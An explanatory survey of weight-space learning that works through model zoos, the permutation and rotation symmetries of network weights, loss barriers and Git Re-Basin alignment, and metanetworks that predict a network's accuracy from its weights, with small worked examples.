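# Weight-space learning: analysing, editing and generating the weights of trained neural networks

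## Trained weights as data

Weight-space learning is a branch of machine learning that uses trained neural networks as data. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Most engineers simply load the finished weights and use the model. Researchers in weight-space learning collect the weights of many networks and study them much as others study photographs or text. They train other models to predict from a network's weights how it was trained or how well it works. They also trace which models descend from which, edit weights to change a network's behaviour, and generate weights for new working networks. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer what they call the first unified classification of this work. They date the field's start to when researchers began to learn from whole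 collections of trained models instead of analysing weights by hand.

### A network with four weights

A very small network is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It takes one number x, passes it through two hidden units and returns one number:

f(x) = v1·relu(w1·x) + v2·relu(w2·x)

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose training has ended with w1 = 1, w2 = −1, v1 = 2 and v2 = 3. For the input x = 2, the first hidden unit gives relu(2) = 2, the second gives relu(−2) = 0, and the output is 2·2 + 3·0 = 4. For x = −2, the hidden units give 0 and 2, and the output is 6. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass. The intermediate values, 2 and 0 in the first pass and 0 and 2 in the second, are the network's activations. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same in both passes.

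The weights (w1, w2, v1, v2) = (1, −1, 2, 3) are one point in a four-dimensional space, called the network's weight space, just as a latitude and a longitude are one point on a map. Every other point in this space is a different setting of the weights for the same architecture, which is the arrangement of units and connections.

Training by gradient descent moves the point. If the correct output for x = 2 is 6, the network's output of 4 has a squared error of 4. The slope of that error is −16 with respect to w1 and −8 with respect to v1. It is zero for w2 and v2 because the second hidden unit outputs zero on this input and doesn't affect the result. Gradient descent shifts each weight a little against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, the point moves to (1.16, −1, 2.08, 3), where the output is about 4.83 and the squared error about 1.38. Training repeats this step over many examples, and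 an engineer can save the weights at any time as a checkpoint, or snapshot.

The same picture holds for larger networks, but with more dimensions. To represent a network with many layers as a single point, researchers list the weights of each layer in a fixed order and join the lists end to end. This order is partly arbitrary. If the two hidden units above are swapped along with their weights, the point becomes (−1, 1, 3, 2), but the network still computes exactly the same function. This is called permutation symmetry, and any method that reads weights has to handle it.

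### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

Instead of training a large network from the beginning, most people take one that is already trained, the base model, and train it further on a narrower task. This is called fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference. If (1, −1, 2, 3) is a base model and the single step above is its fine-tuning, the weight difference is (0.16, 0, 0.08, 0), and we can see that fine-tuning changed only the weights on the route through the first hidden unit. The subtraction is just as easy for a model with several billion weights, but nobody can read the result this way.

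Much fine-tuning now produces a compact difference from the outset. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a matrix of weights undergoes in fine-tuning is simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. They freeze the original matrix W0, which has d rows and k columns, and train only a matrix B of d rows and r columns and a matrix A of r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d or k. The layer then computes

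h = W0·x + B·A·x

B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when fine-tuning begins. In GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, some weight matrices are 12,288 by 12,288, so a full difference for one holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, the two thin matrices hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues applied the method with r = 4 to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 and cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Running a fine-tuned version still requires the base model.

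These small files, called LoRA adapters, suit weight-space learning well. Each is already a weight difference, so there is no need to subtract the base model's weights, and people publish them in large numbers. *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) counts over 22,000 of them for the LLaMA family of language models alone as of 2025, and over one million public checkpoints of all kinds on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

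### Model zoos

A model zoo is a collection of trained networks used as a dataset. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) define a zoo by how it is made. A researcher chooses a dataset, an architecture and a set of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the step size or the method for drawing the initial weights), trains a network for each configuration, and flattens each trained network into a vector of weights. If the networks share an architecture, the zoo is a table with one network per row and one weight per column. The researcher can label each row, for example with the network's accuracy, and train a metanetwork (a network that takes another network's weights as input) to predict the label.

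This should work in principle because, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, the weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does on every possible input. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) state formally that once the source of test data is fixed, every weight vector has exactly one true accuracy, so a function from weights to accuracy exists. Learning that function from a few thousand examples also requires trained networks to be far more orderly than random points. The abstract of *Weight Space Learning*, a 2026 ICML talk, describes the field's central hypothesis as the idea that trained networks occupy lower-dimensional structures within weight space, and that these structures carry information about the individual model.

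*Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, February 2020) introduced the first large zoo built to test such ideas. The team trained about 16,000 small image classifiers and saved each at 20 evenly spaced points in its training, which gave 320,000 snapshots. For each run, they randomly chose one of five image datasets, one of three optimisers (variants of gradient descent) and one of four ways to initialise the weights, along with other settings such as step size and batch size. The architecture also varied in 13,000 of the runs and stayed fixed in the other 3,000. The networks had six to ten layers and between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights.

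Eilertsen and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could recover the training settings from the weights. Measuring the distance between networks' weights did not help, because two networks trained with different settings can be closer together than two trained with the same ones. Given all 92,868 weights of a network with the fixed architecture, learned classifiers recovered every setting tested, except batch size, with fairly high accuracy. A linear classifier given only summary statistics of each layer, such as the mean and the percentiles, was nearly as accurate as the deep one for several settings. Many settings could also be recovered from 5,000 consecutive weights taken from a random place in the network, about 5% of the total on average. The initialisation method was the easiest setting to identify from these local samples, easier than the training images.

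That last result matters for studying behaviour because the property easiest to read from a weight file may be an incidental detail of how training began, and a metanetwork that predicts one property well may be relying on traces of another. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledged that their study covered only small networks of one conventional type and that their method of flattening the weights ignored permutation symmetry.

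Unterthiner and colleagues published their own zoo in the same month. It contained 120,000 image classifiers of 4,970 weights each, which they used to predict accuracy from weights alone. Networks this small are weak, and the best reached 56% on grayscale CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Schürholt and colleagues followed in 2021 with zoos of their own and dropped the labels from the main training stage. Their encoder learns to compress and reconstruct a weight vector, and to give similar codes to altered copies of the same network. They call the code a hyper-representation and use it afterwards to predict whatever property is of interest. *MLDS* (2021), another dataset, labels each network by the source of its training data. A small neural network classified the weights almost perfectly when there were five sources, and was right 46% of the time when there were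 a hundred, where guessing would give 1%.

Researchers disagree about whether a zoo should include networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Unterthiner and colleagues trained one network per configuration, with one seed. They feared that networks differing only in seed would be nearly identical, so a predictor trained on one and tested on another would look better than it is. They suspected such leakage in earlier studies. In one published collection, the quantity to be predicted varied about a hundred times less among networks that differed only in seed than across the whole collection. Schürholt and colleagues argued instead that a single fixed seed may make a zoo too uniform, and they trained up to a thousand networks that differed only in seed. Both concerns are reasonable, and they are compatible as long as nearly identical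 networks stay on the same side of the split between training and test.

Zoos have since grown, though unevenly. *Model Zoos* (2022) contains 50,360 networks and more than 3.8 million saved states. The catalogue in Han and colleagues' survey includes a collection of over 1.4 million neural fields, which are small networks that each store one image or shape by mapping coordinates to values. The same catalogue lists one zoo of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. That zoo contains ten image models trained from scratch and 240 fine-tuned from them. Han and colleagues therefore write that researchers have validated most methods only on small or medium-sized networks.

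### What each kind of study needs

The usual way to learn about a model is to test its outputs. This requires only permission to send inputs, so it works even for a commercial model whose weights are secret. However, it reveals the model's behaviour only on the inputs tested. A tester who tries only positive numbers on the four-weight network will conclude that f(x) = 2x and miss that the network returns 3 for an input of −1.

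Activation-based interpretability research studies a network's internal computations while it runs. This requires a copy of the model, or at least access to those computations, as well as inputs to run through the model. Schürholt and colleagues note that the results depend on how expressive those inputs are. If all the inputs were positive, the second hidden unit of the small network would always have an activation of zero and look dead.

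Reading the weights requires the file and the architecture, but no inputs or forward pass. A reader can tell how the small network behaves on negative numbers from w2 = −1 and v2 = 3. No single weight in a real network can be read this way, so researchers use metanetworks. A metanetwork needs a collection of comparable networks with known labels, and researchers usually get those labels by running the networks. Weight-based prediction therefore moves much of the testing to an earlier stage and to other models.

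Whether to analyse a network's weights instead of running it depends on the purpose. Unterthiner and colleagues concede that testing on held-out data will probably be very hard to beat if the only goal is to measure accuracy. They chose weights mainly to understand training, and saw prediction with less compute as a minor benefit. Analysing weights seems more useful when nobody knows which inputs to try, or when there are too many models to run one by one.

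The boundary between these approaches is loose. Han and colleagues include in weight-space learning some methods that send inputs to a network and summarise its responses. They label these methods "model-free" and include them because the summary serves the same purpose as one computed from weights.

### A young field with unsettled names

Researchers studied trained weights before model zoos existed. Eilertsen and colleagues cite two earlier examples. In 1997, Gallagher and Downs visualised the path of training through weight space. In 2015, Ateniese and colleagues trained a classifier on a set of models to infer facts about another model's undisclosed training data. The models in the 2015 study were not neural networks, but the procedure was similar to that used in later work on neural network weights.

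In their survey, Han and colleagues divide the field into understanding, representation and generation. Understanding covers the structure of weight space, especially the changes to weights that leave a network's function unchanged. Representation means compressing a network's weights into a short vector that can be used for prediction, search or editing. Generation covers every method that produces new weights, including hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network. The scheme is useful but slightly inconsistent, because it puts model editing under representation and model merging under generation, although both change existing weights. It also has no obvious place for weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads, repairs or writes another network's weights without gradient descent. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi tested this practice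 in *WeightBench* (November 2026).

The terminology varies much more than the ideas do. MLDS uses "weight-space analysis", an NVIDIA research blog uses "deep weight spaces", and Atkinson prefers "weight space interpretability". Some of the differences can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Atkinson uses "hypernetwork" for a model that reads weights, while Han and colleagues use it for one that produces them. Atkinson also uses "base model" for whichever network is under study, while in work on fine-tuning it means the network from which fine-tuning starts.

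Under all these names, researchers are asking what they can learn from a network's weights, what they can change by editing them, and what networks they can generate without ordinary training. Each kind of claim needs its own test. A prediction from weights has to hold for networks the metanetwork was not trained on, preferably from a different model zoo, and it should beat simple statistics of the weights. After an edit, researchers have to run the network to check both the behaviour they meant to change and the behaviours they meant to leave alone. A generated network must work when run, and it should also differ from the networks its generator was trained on, because the generator may only have stored copies. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than from understanding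 the weights.

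## Different weights, same function

Swapping the hidden units of the four-weight network changes its weights from (1, −1, 2, 3) to (−1, 1, 3, 2) but leaves its function unchanged. Averaging these two sets of weights gives (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5). Both hidden units then multiply the input by zero, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

Two weight vectors can be far apart and still compute the same function. A metanetwork that processes them as plain lists of numbers may predict different properties for them, even though they are functionally the same network.

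### Permutation symmetry

A layer of hidden units computes σ(W1·x + b). The matrix W1 has one row of weights per unit, b has one constant per unit, and σ is a function such as relu that acts on each unit separately. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W2. To reorder the units, we multiply W1 and b by a permutation matrix P, which only shuffles rows, and replace W2 with W2·Pᵀ, which shuffles the columns to match. The output is then

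W2·Pᵀ·σ(P·W1·x + P·b) = W2·Pᵀ·P·σ(W1·x + b) = W2·σ(W1·x + b)

The first equality holds because σ acts on each unit separately, so shuffling the units before or after applying σ gives the same result. The second holds because Pᵀ undoes P.

A layer of h units has h! orderings (h factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to h), which is 2 for the small network and 3,628,800 for a layer of ten units. The total for a network is the product of the counts for its layers. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate about 10^3498 copies for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image classifier. For comparison, they estimate that the observable universe contains at most 10^82 atoms. Only the random seed determines which copy a training run reaches.

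### Rescaling, adapters and attention

Networks with relu units have another symmetry. For any positive number a, relu(a·z) = a·relu(z), so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a and divide its outgoing weights by a without changing the function. If we double w1 and halve v1, the small network's weights become (2, −1, 1, 3), and it still returns 4 for x = 2. Each network therefore has infinitely many copies of this kind, and we can learn little from the size of a single weight without knowing the weights in the next layer.

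LoRA adapters have a larger version of the same freedom. An adapter stores the product B·A, and for any invertible matrix R with r rows and r columns,

B·A = (B·R)·(R⁻¹·A)

The two thin matrices can therefore look very different while the update to the model stays the same. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) calls a metanetwork GL-invariant if its output is the same for every choice of R in every adapted layer, where GL is the group of invertible matrices. Multiplying B and A together before the metanetwork reads them would avoid this ambiguity, but for the GPT-3 matrices in the previous section it would turn 98,304 numbers back into 151 million.

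The same algebra applies to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. An attention layer has several heads, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on every other, and the value and output matrices determine what passes between them. In the basic design, the query and key matrices act only through their product, so we can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between them, as with B and A. The value and output matrices have the same property. We can also reorder the heads, because the layer adds up their results. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a theorem that basic attention has no other symmetries, apart from a negligible set of exceptional weights.

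Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which places a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on the distance between two positions. Tran and colleagues show that an inserted matrix then cancels only if it commutes with these rotations. For a head of size 128, this cuts the free parameters on the query-key side from 16,384 to 128, while the value-output side keeps all 16,384.

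Transformers also have a symmetry that runs through the whole network. Every layer reads from and adds to a shared vector, the residual stream. If we rotate this vector and rotate every matrix that reads or writes it to match, the output stays the same, provided we first fold the adjustable parts of the normalisation steps into neighbouring weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) arranges all of these symmetries in a hierarchy that widens from permutations to rotations to arbitrary invertible matrices.

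### The quotient space

The fractions 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 are different ways to write one number. In the same way, we can group all the weight settings that symmetries turn into one another and count each group as a single object. The collection of these groups is the quotient space. In the small network, as long as w1 is positive and w2 negative, the function depends only on the products v1·w1 and v2·w2, here 2 and −3, so we can describe it with two numbers instead of four weights.

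Han and colleagues define the quotient space in two ways. One groups weights that compute the same function, and the other groups weights that symmetries connect. The definitions usually agree, but they can differ when a network has idle hidden units. At (1, −1, 2, 0), for example, the second hidden unit has no effect on the output, so changing w2 from −1 to 5 leaves the function the same. Neither swapping units nor positive rescaling can make that change, so the two points are not symmetric copies in the usual sense.

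### The loss barrier

Given two separately trained networks, we would like to know whether they are really different solutions or just differently ordered copies of similar ones. Researchers usually test this by walking in a straight line from one to the other. Let L be the loss, meaning the error on some dataset, and let A and B be the two weight vectors. Ainsworth and colleagues define the loss barrier as

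max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)·A + λ·B) − ½·(L(A) + L(B))

The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its ends. Suppose the correct outputs for the small network are the ones it already gives, 4 for x = 2 and 6 for x = −2. Both copies then have zero loss. The midpoint network outputs 0 for both inputs, so its mean squared error is (16 + 36)/2 = 26, which is also the barrier. If we swap the units of one copy back, the two points coincide and the barrier disappears.

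Two networks with a barrier of about zero between them are linearly mode connected. "Linearly" distinguishes these straight paths from the curved low-loss paths that several groups had found by 2018 between independently trained networks whose straight path had high loss. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight low-loss paths usually appear when the networks shared the early part of their training or when their weights had been aligned first.

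Entezari, Sedghi, Saukh and Neyshabur proposed in 2021 that permutations account for most of these barriers. They conjectured that if a network is wide enough, nearly all solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual form of gradient descent, which works on small random batches of data) can be reordered so that no barrier remains between them. *REPAIR* (2022) states this formally: each network has one reordering, chosen in advance, that removes the barrier on the straight line to every other typical solution. This is a strong claim because, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out, it implies that the networks are already connected by a chain of straight segments before anyone reorders them, since one reordered network would have a barrier-free line to any two of the others. Pairwise experiments test a weaker claim, which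 allows a new reordering for each pair.

Early evidence that reordering neurons could remove the loss barriers between independently trained networks was thin. Entezari and colleagues found that these barriers resembled the barriers between random reorderings of one network. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same resemblance would appear if there were several kinds of solution that no reordering could connect. A direct test has to find a reordering that removes the barrier.

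### Alignment as an assignment problem

Weight matching, one of three methods in *Git Re-Basin*, looks for the ordering of network B's hidden units that brings its weights closest to those of network A. In the small example, if we write each hidden unit as its incoming and outgoing weight, network A has units (1, 2) and (−1, 3), and its swapped copy B has (−1, 3) and (1, 2). The method scores each pairing by multiplying the matching weights and adding the results. Pairing the units in their given order scores 5 + 5 = 10, while pairing them crosswise scores 5 + 10 = 15, so the method selects the crosswise pairing, which restores A's order.

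This is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs when each pair has a known value, and fast exact algorithms exist for it. Deeper networks are harder because reordering a layer affects the matrices on both sides of it, so the best order for one layer depends on the orders chosen for its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their approximation fixes every layer except one, solves the assignment for that layer, then repeats this for other layers until nothing changes. It took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for ResNet50. When they shuffled a network at random, the method recovered the exact shuffle in a few trials.

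Weight matching needs no data and no forward passes. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the units that respond alike. The third method trains the permutation to minimise the loss at the midpoint between the two networks' weights. It gives the best results but takes far more computation.

The reasoning behind weight matching is that if the reordered weights of B are nearly equal to those of A, the networks between them should give nearly the same outputs (*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, 2024). According to Theus and colleagues' summary, the same paper also found that matching mainly lines up the directions in which each weight matrix has its strongest effect, so two networks can connect even if many of their smaller details still differ.

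### What Git Re-Basin found

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and with different data orders. For networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, the team varied the width of two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet20. Barriers remained after weight matching at normal width, but they shrank as the networks grew wider and reached zero between wide ResNets. To the team's knowledge, this was the first such result for two independently trained ResNets.

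On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, alignment cut the barrier between two ResNet50 models by only 67%. The merged model classified 51% of images correctly, whereas a model made by plain averaging got almost none right. The team suspected that the networks were too narrow for such varied data.

In another experiment, they split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, into two parts with different mixes of classes and trained a ResNet20 on each. After alignment, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. A network trained on all the data did better than the merged network, as did combining the predictions of two networks.

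*Git Re-Basin* reports many cases where its methods fail, including narrow networks, networks early in training, and VGG networks trained on MNIST. Even simple MNIST networks fail to align when SGD uses too small a step size or Adam, another optimiser, uses too large a one. Another known failure is ConvNeXt, a newer image architecture with few permutation symmetries to exploit. The sensitivity to step size means that connectivity depends on details of training as well as on the architecture and the data.

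Part of a barrier can also come from averaging itself. *REPAIR* describes a "variance collapse" in averaged networks, where the activations of deeper units vary less and less until they hardly respond to the input. This happens because the signals of matched units are not perfectly correlated. If two signals have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of that variance, and this reduction builds up over many layers. For networks that normalise activations with stored averages, Ainsworth and colleagues recommend recalculating those averages after merging.

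None of these failures refutes the conjecture, because a search that finds no good permutation may have missed one. Ainsworth and colleagues concede that there are so many candidates that the conjecture is "essentially impossible to disprove" for any realistically wide network. The successes are more informative. They show that some separately trained networks are nearly reordered versions of each other, but not how common this is.

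### Extending alignment to transformers

Theus and colleagues used the wider set of symmetries to align transformers. They trained small Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two six-layer versions of the language model GPT-2 on books. Besides weight matching, they tried learned matching, which starts from the weight-matching result and adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. They also ran a version restricted to permutations in the residual stream, to check whether rotations were really necessary. The loss barriers were:

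| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The improvement came from rotations. Learned matching left the order of heads and feed-forward units almost as weight matching had set it, and mainly made small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream. For GPT-2, the loss barrier is much lower than with plain averaging but is not zero. Both types of model were very small by current standards.

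Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tested public models with up to about seven billion weights. Weight matching barely helped. On a small Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, the barrier was 6.58 both before and after matching. Their method, which learns transformations for both networks at once instead of fitting one to the other, reduced that barrier to 1.11 and the barrier for a large Vision Transformer from 6.47 to 0.66. The two large networks were 86% and 83% accurate, and accuracy fell no lower than 69% at the points tested between them.

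Li and Shen also prove that transforming both networks gives no more freedom than transforming one, because any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single one. Even so, transforming both reduced the barrier for a medium-sized Vision Transformer from 1.05 to 0.82. At least some of the barrier left by the one-sided method therefore remained because the search had missed a better transformation, as Ainsworth and colleagues had warned.

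The language model results are mixed. For two versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, the barrier on Wikipedia text fell from 3.74 to 0.18. But the two versions had very similar training, since one learned from a large text collection and the other from the same collection with duplicates removed. A pair of OLMo-7B models, also open, still had a barrier of 1.53.

The low barriers call for some caution because Li and Shen trained the alignment on Wikipedia text and measured the barrier on held-out text from the same source. For Pythia-1B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) is about 17.7 at both ends of the line, but drops to 13.0 a tenth of the way along and then rises to 22.3 in the middle. Since the alignment leaves the endpoints' functions unchanged, the dip suggests that the alignment partly adapted the networks in between to Wikipedia. From the bottom of the dip to the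 middle, the loss rises by about 0.54, more than twice the reported barrier of 0.23.

Tests on other tasks support this reading. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B answered 84% correctly and the aligned, interpolated model 64%. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two solutions to an everyday problem, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, not far above guessing. Li and Shen acknowledge the gap and suggest that more alignment training could narrow it. For now, a low barrier on one dataset is weak evidence that large language models share a solution, and it does not guarantee that interpolated models keep the originals' abilities.

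### Two perfect classifiers that no permutation connects

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a case by hand in which alignment cannot work. The inputs are points (x1, x2) with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is positive only when x1 < 0 and x2 > 0. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of two ReLU units, classify every point correctly. Network A checks x2 in its first layer and x1 in its second, while Network B checks them in the opposite order.

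There are 2!·2! = 4 ways to reorder the units of B. In two cases the midpoint network ignores its input and labels every point negative. In the other two it labels a point positive whenever x2 is at least as large as x1. In all four cases it mislabels a quarter of the square. Reordering units within a layer cannot help, because the two networks carry out the same computation in different layers.

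Inside the square, networks A and B give exactly the same score, −relu(x1) − relu(−x2). Their scores differ only outside it. At (3, 0), for example, A gives −1 and B gives −3, but even there they always agree on the label. They are still different functions on the whole plane, so no symmetry can turn one into the other, and they are different points in the quotient space. Someone who saw only the labels could never tell the networks apart, but someone reading the weights can see which coordinate each network checks first.

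The example does not contradict the conjecture, because the conjecture covers only solutions that SGD is likely to find and these two networks were not trained. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that linear connectivity comes from the training procedure and not from the architecture alone, though they do not know the mechanism. A failed alignment is therefore poor evidence that two models behave differently.

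## Predicting a model's properties from its weights

Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its accuracy, so a metanetwork that predicts accuracy should give the same prediction for every reordered copy. Some of the earliest predictors did this by reducing the weights to a few statistics that do not depend on order. Later predictors take every weight as input and have the symmetry built into their architecture.

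In all this work, researchers train a metanetwork on part of a labelled model zoo and check its predictions on the rest. The metanetwork may predict a network's test accuracy, its training data or one of its hyperparameters, and it receives no test data.

Researchers mostly score predictions of a numerical property with R² or Kendall's τ. R² compares the predictor's squared error with the error from predicting the same value for every network. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than that constant. Kendall's τ measures only ranking. It is the share of pairs of networks ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so a τ of 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs are in the right order.

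### Fifty-six statistics

The zoo that Unterthiner and colleagues published has about 30,000 networks for each of four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). Every network has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and a final fully connected layer. The team chose the values of seven hyperparameters at random for each network.

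They summarised each layer's weights with seven numbers: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. They did the same for its biases, the constants added to each unit. Four layers with two groups of seven numbers give 56 statistics per network. Their best predictor was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on 15,000 networks per dataset and tested it on the remaining 15,000 or so. They also tried other inputs, with these R² scores:

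| Input to the predictor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Final layer's weights only | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Eight layer norms | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
| Hyperparameters only | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Learning rate only | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

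The norm here is the sum of the absolute values in a layer, so the predictor in the fourth row uses only the overall size of the weights and biases. Oddly, the 56 statistics work better than the weights they come from. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that their predictors could not learn to sort thousands of numbers, which computing quartiles requires, and that fewer inputs are easier to learn from.

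These scores are high partly because the zoo contains many failed networks. On three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy is about 10%, the same as random guessing. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every network that failed and above 0.1 in every network that worked. Since all biases started at zero, a small one may simply mean that training made little progress.

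The predictors also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less well. Within a dataset, τ was between 0.85 and 0.93. Across datasets, it ranged from 0.60, for a predictor trained on SVHN networks and tested on MNIST networks, to 0.80, for one trained on MNIST networks and tested on CIFAR-10 networks. The predicted accuracies were often far off, because most MNIST networks score above 60% and no CIFAR-10 network does. But even in the worst case, the predictor ranked about 80% of pairs of networks correctly.

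### Layers that respect reordering

Layer statistics don't record which weight belongs to which unit. In early 2023, two groups designed metanetworks that keep this information. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) introduced DWSNets, and *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced neural functional networks. Zhou, Yang and colleagues note that one of their network's two versions uses a layer mathematically equivalent to the one in DWSNets.

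Consider a weight matrix X between two hidden layers. We can reorder its rows and its columns, since both correspond to hidden units. A metanetwork layer turns X into a new matrix of the same shape, and if we reorder the rows or columns of X, the new matrix should change in the same way. The most general linear layer with this property is

L(X)ij = a·Xij + b·(sum of column j) + c·(sum of row i) + d·(sum of all entries)

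where training sets a, b, c and d. Let a = c = 1 and b = d = 0, and let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The row sums are 3 and 7, so the output has the rows (4, 5) and (10, 11). If we swap the rows of X, the output has the rows (10, 11) and (4, 5), which are the same rows swapped.

For a 100 by 100 weight matrix, this restriction reduces the number of parameters in the linear layer from 100 million (10,000 × 10,000) to four. In practice, the metanetwork keeps several numbers for each weight instead of one, so a, b, c and d become small matrices.

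A complete network has several weight matrices that share units. When the layer updates the weight from unit j to unit i, it therefore also adds the sum of the weights entering unit j, the sum of those leaving unit i, and a total for each of the other matrices. Several such layers, with a nonlinear function between them, make an equivariant metanetwork. To predict a single number such as accuracy, the metanetwork sums or averages over the units, which makes the result invariant, and passes the result to a small ordinary network.

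Swapping two of a network's inputs or outputs, such as two pixels or two classes, changes the function it computes. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. One version treats only hidden units as interchangeable. The other treats all units as interchangeable, which takes fewer parameters, and adds position labels to the inputs and outputs so that the metanetwork can tell them apart.

On the zoo of Unterthiner and colleagues, the first version reached a τ of 0.934 for CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.915 for the method using the 56 statistics, which later papers call StatNN. The difference was larger for SVHN networks, at 0.931 against 0.843. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) confirms the advantage over StatNN on networks whose hyperparameter configurations were absent from the predictor's training data. This is a mild test, since the zoo has one network per configuration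 and the test configurations come from the same ranges as the training ones.

The gains were much greater on neural fields. Navon and colleagues trained one small network to store each image in MNIST, then trained metanetworks to identify the digit from the weights alone. An ordinary network that took the weights as a flat list was right 18% of the time, against about 10% for guessing. Adding reordered copies to its training data raised this to 29%, and first aligning all the fields with the method from *Git Re-Basin* raised it to 59%. DWSNets reached 86%. On Fashion-MNIST they reached 67%, or 75% when the training set held ten separately trained fields for each image.

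Navon and colleagues also proved that DWSNets can approximate a forward pass of the network they take as input. A metanetwork of this kind could therefore estimate a network's outputs instead of relying on indirect signs of its behaviour, but the proof does not show that training finds such a solution.

These layers are specific to one architecture, so they must be derived again for each new type of network. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) presents an algorithm that constructs suitable layers automatically and applies it to a zoo of 10,000 recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

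### Metanetworks for LoRA adapters

A metanetwork for LoRA adapters should also give the same prediction whichever invertible matrix R we insert, with its inverse, between B and A. One way to ensure this is to multiply B on the left by a learned matrix M, and A on the right by a learned matrix N. Neither interferes with R, which then cancels when we multiply the results:

(M·B·R)·(R⁻¹·A·N) = M·B·A·N

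If M has 16 rows and N has 16 columns, the product MN has only 256 entries, however large the full update is. *Learning on LoRAs* develops metanetwork layers that respect this symmetry. In 2024, Salama, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen instead used simple statistics of an adapter's weights to estimate the size of its fine-tuning dataset.

### Networks as graphs

A graph metanetwork avoids a new derivation by turning any network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) introduced one design, and Kofinas and colleagues introduced another, Neural Graphs, in 2024. Each unit becomes a node that carries its bias, and each weight becomes an edge. The four-weight network from the start of this report becomes a graph with four nodes (the input, the two hidden units and the output) and four edges, which carry w1, w2, v1 and v2.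 In a convolutional network, each filter's output becomes a node.

The metanetwork then updates the graph in rounds. In each round, it uses each edge's weight and the nodes at its ends to compute a message, adds up the messages arriving at each node, and uses the total to update that node. In the small network, the first round carries information about w1 to the first hidden unit, and the second carries it to the output, where it can combine with v1. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, reordering the hidden units only reorders the nodes. At the end, the metanetwork averages over all nodes to get an invariant summary, which it uses for the prediction.

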